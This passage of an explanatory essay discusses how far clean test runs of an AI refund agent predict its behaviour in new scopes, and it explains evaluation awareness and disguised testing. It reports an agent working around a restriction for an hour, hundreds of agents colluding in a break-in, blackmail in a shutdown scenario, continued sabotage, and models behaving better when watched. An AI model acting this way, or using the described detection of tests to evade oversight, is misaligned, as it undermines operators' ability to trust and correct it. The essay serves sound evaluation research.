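w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A new scope can change this total even if the agent handles each kind of request exactly as before.

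Suppose 18 of the 20 clean runs were routine and two were irregular, such as a return without a receipt. Under the uniform prior, the 20 runs pooled give a mean failure probability of 1/22, or 4.5%. The shop now wants to give the agent a queue in which half the requests are irregular. With a separate uniform prior for each kind, the mean is 5% for routine requests and 25% for irregular ones, so the mean failure probability for the new queue is 15%.

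Part of this increase comes from estimating the two kinds separately, which adds an imaginary failure to each. Separate estimates would give 7% even for the original mix, and the new mix raises that to 15%. The 25% for irregular requests is also very uncertain because it rests on two runs, and its 95% upper bound is 63%.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that some models are much more sensitive to the mix of questions than others. GPT-4o answered 91% of one set of reading questions correctly but only 55% of another. If the second set's share of the questions rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's success rate falls from 87% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the two sets, so the same change lowers its success rate only from 89% to 85%.

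Which model is better can therefore depend on the scope. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on the first set and far behind on the second. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 review, recommends checking whether an apparent difference between agents depends on the tasks.

Reweighting can't estimate the failure rate for a kind of request the session didn't include. Suppose a tenth of the new requests concern insurance, and the operator knows nothing about how the agent handles them. A uniform prior gives the insurance requests a mean failure probability of 50%. If the 4.5% holds for the other requests, the mean for the whole scope is 9.1%, and more than half of that comes from the insurance requests.

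The shares themselves may be uncertain. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a range for each share. If m of the M requests in a usage log were of a certain kind, its expected share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight of the assessor's prior opinion, measured in imaginary requests. With s = 2, a log of 20 requests that includes two irregular ones gives a range of 9% to 18%. A log of 2,000 that includes 200 gives almost exactly 10%.

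Tunctürk and colleagues applied their approach to a system that reads hazard statements from the European Chemicals Agency's web pages. Three language models read each page, and a program takes a majority vote. Some substances have one hazard statement and others several. The researchers first fixed the share of single-statement substances at 20%, then let it vary from 5% to 35%; they assumed these shares for illustration rather than taking them from a usage log. Letting the share vary widened the range for the system's failure probability from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so most of the uncertainty came from limited testing of the models, not from the mix of substances.

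### Occasions to fail

The shop may also want to know whether the agent leaves other customers' data alone. Suppose the agent could see only the order it needed in 17 of the 20 runs, and in the other three it could also have opened other customers' records but did not. The session's exposure to this kind of failure, meaning the number of runs in which the failure could have occurred, is 3.

The operator therefore has only three observations of restraint from the 20 runs. With a uniform prior, the mean probability that the agent misuses such an opportunity is 1 in 5, and the 95% upper bound is 53%. If opportunities remain as rare as in the session, the probability of misuse is 15% × 20% = 3% per run. If wider permissions create an opportunity in every run, it rises to 20%, although the agent has not changed. If the session had included no opportunities, even a thousand clean runs would not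 have changed the operator's estimate of the agent's restraint.

An opportunity also has to be one that the agent is able to use. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, sorts behavior at safety-critical moments into safe actions, unsafe actions and no useful action. An agent that gets lost in a menu does no harm, but a measure that counts every harmless outcome would credit it with making a safe choice. The study therefore also reports

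safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions)

If the refund agent crashed in one of the three runs before it could reach the other customers' records, only the remaining two runs are evidence of restraint.

The opposite mistake is to overlook attempts that something else blocked. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and succeeded in 41%, measured in two versions of the test environment. An operator who looks only at outcomes would miss many of these attempts. Blocked attempts matter most when the operator is about to remove whatever blocked them.

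Testers can create exposure on purpose. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary, harmless-sounding requests that would cross a safety boundary if the agent simply carried them out. The agent gets no warning and attempts each task five times. The main score is the share of tasks with no violation in any attempt. An agent that stops to ask the user avoids a violation but leaves the task incomplete.

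Exposure matters for ordinary mistakes too. If every tool worked throughout the session, the operator has not seen what the agent does when a payment request times out. Rabanser and colleagues measure this robustness by making tools fail on purpose and dividing the agent's accuracy during those failures by its normal accuracy.

### What has to stay the same

Suppose all 20 refunds were for less than 50 euros and the agent handled them correctly. This result supports the claim that the agent handles refunds correctly, but it would be just as probable if the agent handled refunds below 50 euros correctly and larger ones wrongly. Only the operator's prior can therefore favor one claim over the other.

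The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with an invented color word. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect the others to be green. Goodman called a property projectible if observed cases of it support predictions about unobserved ones. Green is projectible and grue is not, but the difference isn't a matter of logic. Goodman's explanation was that people have long used words like "green" to make predictions.

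That explanation is less useful to an operator than to a jeweler. A manager who has seen a clerk handle small refunds well can expect the clerk to manage a large one, because managers have long experience with clerks, but nobody has comparable experience with a new language model. Whether "handles refunds" is projectible for this agent is partly an empirical question, which the operator can investigate by including some large refunds in the test.

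Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask which causes must work the same way in two settings for a result to carry over, a problem they call transportability. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and the population of New York is older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, a researcher can combine the Los Angeles effects with New York's age distribution:

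P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that people receive treatment x, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The calculation for the half-irregular queue has the same form, with the kind of request in place of age.

The formula can fail if the researcher groups people by something that tends to go with age, such as language skill, instead of by age itself. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, people with the same skill level are younger in New York than in Los Angeles and may respond differently. An operator could make the same mistake by grouping requests by the length of the customer's message. Long messages may have indicated complicated cases during the test, but in December they may be long only because customers add friendly greetings.

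You can't tell from the figures alone whether a grouping is safe to use, because different causal structures can produce the same data. Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and mark each mechanism that might differ between the settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked assumes that it works the same way in both. If every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over from the first setting. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) develops a procedure for deciding from such a diagram whether the two settings have enough in common for results to carry over.

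For the refund agent, the mechanisms include which requests arrive, what the tools return, and how the model turns a request into an action. Reweighting the old results is enough if only the mix of requests changes, but it can't correct for the change if the developer replaces the model.

Many differences between settings are harmless. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) explains that researchers need to adjust for a characteristic only if it changes the effect and its distribution differs between the settings. For example, it won't matter if the shop sells more blue kettles next year, as long as the agent treats blue and white kettles alike.

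Pearl and Bareinboim say that researchers would rather list threats to a conclusion than state the assumptions it needs, because explicit assumptions attract criticism. A written list of assumptions is more useful to the operator, who can check them when the agent's scope changes.

### How far each kind of evidence reaches

A single session yields several kinds of evidence, and some of them carry over to a new scope much better than others.

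| Evidence | Where it carries over | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Scopes with the same kinds of task, after reweighting | Gives no rate for new kinds of task |
| One demonstrated capability | Any scope where the same agent has the same tools | Shows that the agent can do something, not how often it will |
| One observed failure mode | Any scope where the same trigger can occur | Its frequency may be different there |
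| Restraint without an opportunity | Nowhere | No run tested the agent's restraint |
| Enforced permission limit | Any task, while the limit is in place and works | Doesn't show what the agent would do without it |
| Understood cause of success or failure | Any scope where the same cause operates | The explanation may be wrong or incomplete |

An operator can generalize more from one observed failure than from one clean run. If the agent once misread a date in American format and paid a late claim, the operator knows that this can happen wherever such dates occur, whereas a correct reading shows only that the agent sometimes gets them right.

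A permission limit carries over well because it does not depend on the agent's judgment. If the payment system rejects every refund above 50 euros, it will do so even when the customer is angry, the product is unfamiliar or the agent is confused. The operator still has to confirm that the agent has no other way to pay. An instruction not to exceed 50 euros carries over less well because it works only if the agent follows it. Raising an enforced limit to 500 euros removes the protection that made the earlier session safe, and that session contains no evidence about how the agent will use the higher limit.

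If the operator knows why an agent acted as it did, the evidence can extend to cases that the session never included. An agent that refused a late refund because it checked the order record should also refuse a customer who lies about the date, while one that relied on the date the customer gave will probably pay.

The agent's own explanation of its decision may be wrong. A better check is to submit the same request twice, changing only the date in the order record. If the decision changes even though the customer's story stays the same, the operator has good evidence that the date in the record caused the change. The test doesn't show whether the agent uses the record in the same way when the customer writes in another language or the order contains ten items.

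### Giving old runs partial credit

Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so runs from before a change of scope usually remain somewhat relevant. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, report that the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, and they understand why some would find this too strict.

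A hierarchical model treats the failure probabilities for different kinds of task as separate but related, so the old runs count as partial evidence about the new kinds. In a very simple version, irregular refunds have either the same failure probability as routine ones or an unrelated one, and the operator considers both possibilities equally likely before the session.

With uniform priors, the probability of 20 clean runs is 1/21 if the failure probability is shared, and 1/19 × 1/3 = 1/57 if the two are unrelated. The session therefore raises the probability of a shared value from 50% to 73%. The mean failure probability for irregular requests is then

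0.73 × 4.5% + 0.27 × 25% = 10%

This estimate lies between the 4.5% from complete pooling and the 25% from estimating the two kinds separately. It depends heavily on how similar the operator thought the two kinds were. An operator who started with a 90% probability of a shared value would get 5%, and one who started with 10% would get 20%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a more flexible version, in which the success rates for related kinds of task come from a common distribution. The data and the assessor's prior determine how much the results for each kind influence the estimates for the others. They designed the model for tasks that each start in a fresh chat, and they warn that it does not suit an agent whose results on different tasks depend on one another through memory or tool use.

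The chemical study used the same kind of statistical model. None of its three language models made a mistake on substances with a single hazard statement. Yet the highest estimate of the failure probability for these substances was 7.6% for GPT-5-mini, 11.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13.7% for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, because the language models had failed to different extents on the other substances.

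An operator may instead have reason to think that the new setting is no harder than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, build this belief into conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the least favorable posterior. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. The assessor states three things beforehand:

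1. For winter, 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios.
2. The same confidence for summer.
3. 90% confidence that the car is no worse in summer than in winter.

After 200 clean summer scenarios, the calculated confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 90%, as much as an estimated 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving raises confidence less and less, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether the car really does no worse in summer than in winter.

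These percentages seem too high for the stated assumptions, and the short paper omits the proof. The assumptions allow a 10% chance that the car never fails in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 summer scenarios. A prior that includes this possibility and satisfies all three assumptions gives 83% and 85% instead of 84% and 90%. The example still shows how old evidence can partly count in a new setting that is believed to be no worse.

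Formulas in the earlier paper by Salako and colleagues apply to the refund agent. Suppose the operator from before, who was 60% confident that the agent fails in at most 0.1% of runs, has the same confidence for a new scope. The operator is also 90% confident that the agent will do no worse in the new scope than in the old one. Twenty clean runs in the old scope then guarantee 80% confidence that the agent's failure rate in that scope is at most 5%. They also guarantee 70% confidence in the same bound for the new scope, before the agent has done any runs there.

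More old runs raise this figure to at most 82%, after about 100 clean runs. It then falls, returning to 60% after about 1,200. As Salako and colleagues explain, the operator's statements do not rule out an agent that is excellent in the old scope and poor in the new one. A very long clean record in the old scope makes such an agent more probable relative to one that is merely good in both. A better argument that the two scopes are similar could prevent the fall.

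Salako and colleagues also describe what can justify a claim of "no worse". One of the clearest cases is a test with a larger share of difficult tasks than actual use. If half the test requests are irregular and only a tenth of real ones are, the probability of failure should be no higher in actual use than in the test. This holds only if irregular requests are harder for the agent and each kind of request is as hard in the test as in actual use.

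### Longer tasks

A longer task gives the agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability 0.995 and the steps are independent, the agent completes 20 steps with probability 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, and 200 steps with probability about 37%. To complete 200 steps 90% of the time, it could fail on only about 1 step in 1,900.

Twenty clean 20-step runs contain 400 clean steps in total. With a uniform prior on the failure probability per step, the next 20-step run has a 95% chance (401/421) of being clean, and a 200-step run has a 67% chance (401/601).

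This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent notices and corrects its own mistakes, and too optimistic if later steps are harder, for instance because the agent builds on an early error or loses track of an instruction. A short run can't show how the agent behaves after several hours.

For safety failures, the number of opportunities matters more than the number of steps. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) considers an agent that has a probability of at least ε of committing a violation at each opportunity, given that it has committed none so far. The probability that it gets through n opportunities without a violation is then at most

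(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1%, an agent has at most a 37% chance of getting through 100 opportunities without a failure. A short task with many payments may contain more opportunities than a long task that is mostly reading.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. During limited, monitored use, OpenAI saw unwanted behavior that its existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way around a restriction. A ten-minute test would not have revealed this failure.

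Some individual steps looked acceptable, but the sequence led to something OpenAI would not have approved. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to retain instructions and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI's account is self-reported and gives no failure rates. But it illustrates that a kind of failure may be missing entirely from a model's record on short tasks, and no calculation from the success rate per step would reveal it.

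### Many copies

Forty copies of the refund agent handle forty times as many requests, so the expected number of failures is also forty times as high. The copies may also fail together. If the shop changes its returns policy and the agent misunderstands the new wording, all forty copies will make the same mistake until somebody stops them. An operator watching a single copy may catch the first wrong payment before the agent makes another.

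Other failures require more than one copy of the agent. Two copies might look up the same order, each see that nobody has refunded it, and both pay the customer. Each run would look correct on its own. This kind of failure can't occur in a session where one copy handles 20 requests one after another.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far more serious. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

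The group of agents achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Testing each agent in isolation would not have shown how the agents behave when they can exchange information and divide up work.

Many of the agents had mistakenly received impossible tasks in a cybersecurity test, so their behavior does not indicate how often refund agents would cooperate in this way. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing else important without a note. The case shows that an operator who assumes copies are kept apart needs a separate test of that assumption.

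Using several agents on the same request can also make a system more reliable. In the chemical study, the majority vote corrected 36 of the 37 errors that individual models made. But GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, while the vote failed once, so voting reduced the effect of the weaker models' errors without clearly improving on the best model.

The voting procedure can also fail. Its only error occurred when one model did not answer, so a hazard statement counted only if both remaining models reported it. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voting program itself failed on 5% of requests, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. Their study covered only nine substances, and when they counted each substance once rather than every repeat, they could not distinguish the vote's performance from the best model's.

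### Changes to the agent

A new model, a rewritten instruction or an additional tool can change how the agent handles every request. The operator can count the old runs as partial evidence if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse, but confidence in that claim should reflect how often similar changes have made agents worse.

Suppose the agent failed once in 20 runs because its instructions did not mention delivery charges, and the operator adds a sentence about them. In a conventional program, an engineer can often trace which parts a change affects, but a language model reads all of its instructions in every run, so the new sentence may also affect requests unrelated to delivery.

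Repeating the 19 successful requests can reveal whether the new sentence has caused other errors, and new requests with delivery charges can show whether the repair works in general. Repeating just the request that failed gives only weak evidence that the repair works. If the agent had a 10% chance of failing on it before the change, it would pass all five repeats 59% of the time even if the repair did nothing.

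Understanding the cause of an incident makes a repair easier to trust. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to check whether the behavior came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned measures would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring for its long-running model by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. OpenAI notes that the model does not always repeat the same action in a replay. Such a test is also better evidence about failures OpenAI already knew about than about new ones.

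An agent that keeps notes can change without any update. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a way to detect harmful changes of this kind in an agent's replies. The researchers give the same model the same request with and without its accumulated memory. They attribute a violation to the memory only if the agent misbehaves with it, behaves safely without it, and produces unsafe content that they can trace to something in the memory. After the agent has been in service for a month, an operator could run the same comparison on the original 20 refund requests.

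## When the agent behaves differently under observation

A clean session can come from a reliable agent, an unreliable one that was lucky, or an observation-dependent one, which behaves well when somebody seems to be watching and may not otherwise. We would expect a clean session from an observation-dependent agent, so a clean session can't be evidence that an agent isn't observation-dependent.

### Three hypotheses about one session

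Suppose the operator starts with a 60% probability that the refund agent is reliable and fails in 1% of runs, and a 35% probability that it is unreliable and fails in 10%. The remaining 5% is the probability that the agent's behavior depends on observation and that it never fails in a run it treats as watched. The table applies Bayes' rule to 20 runs without a failure.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of 20 clean runs | Product | Posterior |
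|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60% | 0.818 | 0.491 | 84% |
| Unreliable | 35% | 0.122 | 0.043 | 7% |
| Observation-dependent | 5% | 1 | 0.050 | 9% |

The session gives the operator good reason to think the agent is reliable, but it also raises the probability that the agent is observation-dependent. Clean runs count mainly against the hypothesis that the agent is unreliable, and the probability that hypothesis loses goes to the other two. If the observation-dependent agent also failed in 1% of watched runs, its posterior would be 7%, still above its prior of 5%.

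The 9% chance that the agent is observation-dependent matters more if such an agent fails often when it detects no observer. If it fails in 30% of those runs, the operator should expect, after the session, failures in 1.6% of further watched runs and 4.1% of unwatched ones. More than half of the 4.1% comes from the possibility that the agent is observation-dependent. An operator who had never considered that possibility would expect 1.7% in both cases.

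Watching the agent for longer doesn't help. After about 250 clean runs, the agent would be as likely to be observation-dependent as reliable, because a reliable agent has only an 8% chance of completing that many runs without a failure. If both kinds of agent failed in 1% of watched runs, the probability of observation dependence would instead level off just below 8%.

### Causes that need no intent

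An agent can do better under supervision even if it doesn't recognize that it is being tested. During the session, the payment tool may require a person to approve each refund, and the agent may recheck the amount while writing the approval request. Test requests written by employees tend to include the order number and stick to one problem, while real customers often forget the number and put several complaints in one message. A supervisor can also answer questions that the agent would have to guess at on the night shift, when nobody is there to answer.

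These are ordinary differences in what the agent receives, and the operator can test them one at a time. For example, the operator can find out whether the approval step matters by removing it in a copy of the shop's system and changing nothing else.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. It is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably in a test. Any detail could reveal the test, and the operator may not know which details the model notices. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clues in the task, such as a request that hardly anybody would make in real life, from clues in the environment, such as implausible replies from a simulated tool.

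Clues that a task is a test make the evidence less unreliable if the same tasks turn up in real use, because the clues will affect the agent's behavior there too. A request to send 10,000 euros to a stranger's account looks like a test whether or not it is genuine. But if every test order has a delivery date in the future, the agent gets a clue that real orders will never contain.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models and found that their awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. Choosing requests that customers really make may therefore work better than making the simulated records more realistic. Removing instructions that told the models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the awareness.

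### How often models recognize a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published tests that gave OpenAI's o3 model opportunities to falsify logs, claim to have finished an impossible task or deliberately underperform. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced how the model came to suspect it was being tested. In some runs of these tests, it wrote that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. The share of such runs rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant to improve the model's capabilities, although that stage contained no alignment tests or safety training. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

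Developers now discuss the problem in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and noted that the model did not always state its awareness. Anthropic reported significantly higher stated awareness in Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

A model can mention tests less often than another model and still be better at spotting them. Souly and colleagues at AISI had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. But when the researchers asked both models to tell these tests from real use, Opus 4.5 did slightly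 better.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 records of chats and agent runs, 413 of them from tests. The study chose up to five questions for each model that best brought out this ability, such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a real need. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of the three companies compared scored higher than its predecessors.

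These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided the models answer honestly, which nobody has yet tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that a model's answer afterwards doesn't show whether it recognized the test while working. The real conversations came from public collections, and most of the real agent runs were coding sessions, so the scores may not apply to a shop's refund requests.

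Models also mistake real work for a test. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, nine leading models in an earlier study all tended to guess "test" too often. An agent that makes this mistake may behave as well unobserved as it does in a test.

A model may detect a test without showing any sign of it in its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from real ones in six models with publicly available parameters. At its best point in each model, the probe scored above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's reading for a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would contain any. The test prompts and the real ones came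 from different collections, so the probe may partly have picked up differences in subject or style.

### Whether recognition changes what a model does

None of these measurements shows that a model behaves differently once it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) treats recognition and behavior as separate questions and cites evidence that recognizing a test often has only a small effect on behavior. In one study it cites, only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. In another, models' statements about being in a test had little effect on what they did.

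Larger effects appear when researchers tell the model whether anyone is watching. Fadelli (2026), in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. But the models chose between two written options, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of each value from the wording of its rule. The results also don't show how a model behaves when it has to work out whether anyone is watching.

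Comparing cases where a model suspects a test with cases where it doesn't can also mislead. In Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen3-32B went through with the task in 14.5% of the cases labeled aware and 46.1% of those labeled unaware. Two other models showed gaps in the same direction. But the aware cases included more hypothetical scenarios, so differences in the tasks may account for part of the gap.

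Researchers can isolate the effect of test awareness by suppressing the internal signs of it in a model and running the same test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated company where the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that suppressing 28 internal patterns associated with tests reduced the share of runs in which the model said it recognized a test from 71% to 3%. The model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. At that rate, 20 runs would have a 78% chance of showing blackmail at least once, while 20 runs of the unaltered model would probably have shown none. In a passage quoted by NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*, Anthropic concluded that the model's awareness of the test may have contributed to its good behavior.

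This is the most direct evidence that an agent's clean record can depend on it recognizing a test, but it comes from one model in one contrived scenario. Suppressing the patterns may also have changed more than the model's belief that it was being tested. For instance, if "fictional" was one of the concepts removed, the model may have become worse at judging the situation in general.

Similar experiments on later models found smaller effects. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported modest increases in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and limited effects on its other tests. Anthropic's text, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests the innocent explanation that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes attempted misuse, and that it would do the same in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude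 Mythos Preview, reports that suppression had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power, and that misbehavior remained below the level of two earlier models that Anthropic had not altered.

Awareness of being tested can even make a model look worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that several of the company's models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the researchers compared six models' results on a test with similar situations in anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models stated that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

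The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. When they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, they succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a related pattern in Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits.

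A refund agent could make the same kind of mistake. It may pay doubtful claims if it decides the session is a test of customer service, or refuse valid ones if it suspects a test for fraud. The session could then make the agent look better or worse than it will be on the night shift.

OpenAI's result comes from a study of six of its own models on one kind of task, and the researchers matched the test cases to real ones only approximately. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though its success rates were too low.

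### Evidence that can tell the hypotheses apart

The operator needs runs in which the three agents would behave differently. Suppose the shop slips 20 requests into the agent's normal queue, the agent takes them for ordinary unwatched work, and somebody checks the results later. An observation-dependent agent that fails on 30% of such requests has a 0.08% chance of completing all 20 without a failure, while the reliable agent has an 82% chance. A clean result would therefore favor the reliable agent over the observation-dependent one by about 1,000 to 1, and the probability of observation dependence would fall from 9% after the first session to about 0.01%.

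This depends on the agent taking the runs for unwatched work. If it recognized half of them as tests, independently from run to run, it would fail in 15% of the runs overall, and the ratio would drop to 21 to 1. The ratio would be lower still if a single mistake, such as an unusual account name, could reveal all 20 runs as tests. A 10% chance of such a mistake would lower it to 8 to 1, and more runs under the same account name would hardly raise it.

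The ratio also depends on how often the agent fails when it thinks nobody is watching. If it failed in 2% of those runs instead of 30%, 20 clean runs would favor the reliable agent by only 1.2 to 1.

Souly and colleagues have shown that simulated runs can be hard to recognize, at least for programming. They took summaries of tasks from AISI's use of Claude Code, a programming agent, and had another model simulate the user and the replies from tools. The tested models then tried to tell the simulated runs from the real ones. Most did worse than chance (50%), and the best was right 62% of the time.

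The four models that Souly and colleagues tested could still recognize the runs that offered an opportunity for sabotage. The study found no sabotage by any of them, but it lists evaluation awareness among the reasons for caution about this result. Routine refunds are therefore the easiest runs for the shop to disguise, but they may give the agent no occasion for the failures the shop fears most. A request that would let the agent see other customers' data provides such an occasion, but it is also more likely to make the agent suspicious.

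Testers can give a model a run in which misbehavior is already under way instead of waiting for the model to start it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. No model had started any sabotage unprompted, but Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time. Opus 4.7 never did. The models may recognize these tests too, so the 7% is not an estimate of what Mythos Preview would do in real use.

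A tester can check how well a test is disguised by comparing how often the model mentions a test in disguised runs and in real ones. The developers of a model called Beam made this comparison for their safety tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the rates were similar, except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It adds that a model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of one.

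Checking records from actual deployment avoids the need to disguise a test, because the work is real. The shop could check a random sample of last month's refunds in detail, as long as the agent couldn't tell when handling them which ones would be checked. Limited use of OpenAI's long-running model revealed behavior that its tests had missed. But rare failures have few chances to occur in real use, and checkers can overlook those that do.

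An agent may also believe it is being watched in deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that behaves well only where it believes it is monitored. If the refund agent expected audits last month, its clean record shows how it behaves when it expects them. That is enough for a shop that keeps auditing, but the record may not predict the agent's behavior in a service where it has reason to believe nobody keeps logs.

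OpenAI has also developed a method that lies between tests and real use. A new model continues real conversations, with identifying details removed and tool replies simulated. The shop could do the same with last month's refund requests before switching to a new model. Inconsistent replies from the simulated tools can still show the model that it is being tested, and OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

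Evidence from inside the model could help an operator interpret runs that have already been watched. If a probe showed no sign that the agent had recognized a test in any of the 20 clean runs, it would be less likely that the agent's good behavior depended on being observed. Such readings deserve little weight at present, because most operators use models whose internal activity only the developer can inspect, and a probe that scores just above 0.7 makes many mistakes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, which can inspect its own models, still considers it possible that they recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

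### A hypothesis that fits every good result

The third hypothesis may seem unfair to the agent, because someone can use it to dismiss good performance in the session by saying the agent knew it was being watched, and good performance in disguised runs by saying it saw through the disguise. Someone who reasons like this will never trust any agent.

The objection is a good reason not to give the hypothesis a high probability merely because it is conceivable. In the example, an operator who lowered the starting probability of observation dependence from 5% to 1%, adding the difference to the unreliable agent, would finish the session with it at just under 2%. An operator who started it at 20%, taking the difference from the unreliable agent, would finish at 28%. Since the session does so little to correct the starting figure, the operator needs other evidence for it, preferably a measured difference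 between tests and real use for the same model. The experiments above don't supply that figure for a refund agent. Five of 25 models had a gap above 1%, and there were 13 cases of blackmail in 180 altered runs. These results show that the possibility is real, but not how probable it is in a shop.

The hypothesis also makes testable predictions. The version in the example predicts about six failures in 20 runs that the agent believes are unwatched. If none of the runs fails, anyone who still holds that version has to claim that the agent recognized them as tests. The operator can check this by asking the model to sort the disguised runs from real ones. If it does no better than chance, it probably didn't recognize them, although a model could hide the ability by answering wrongly on purpose. OpenAI's study of warnings also tested the common version of the hypothesis, in which models behave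 better when they suspect a test, and the result was the opposite for those six models.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model inclined to sabotage might act only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, or might wait for some other trigger. No test session would reveal that inclination. But the hypothesis that a model would sabotage only under such conditions can't be more probable than the hypothesis that it is inclined to sabotage at all, and such a model does harm only where the conditions occur. The operator can ask whether the agent's proposed scope includes them, for example whether the agent could make a payment that leaves no record.

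## How people revise their trust after watching an agent

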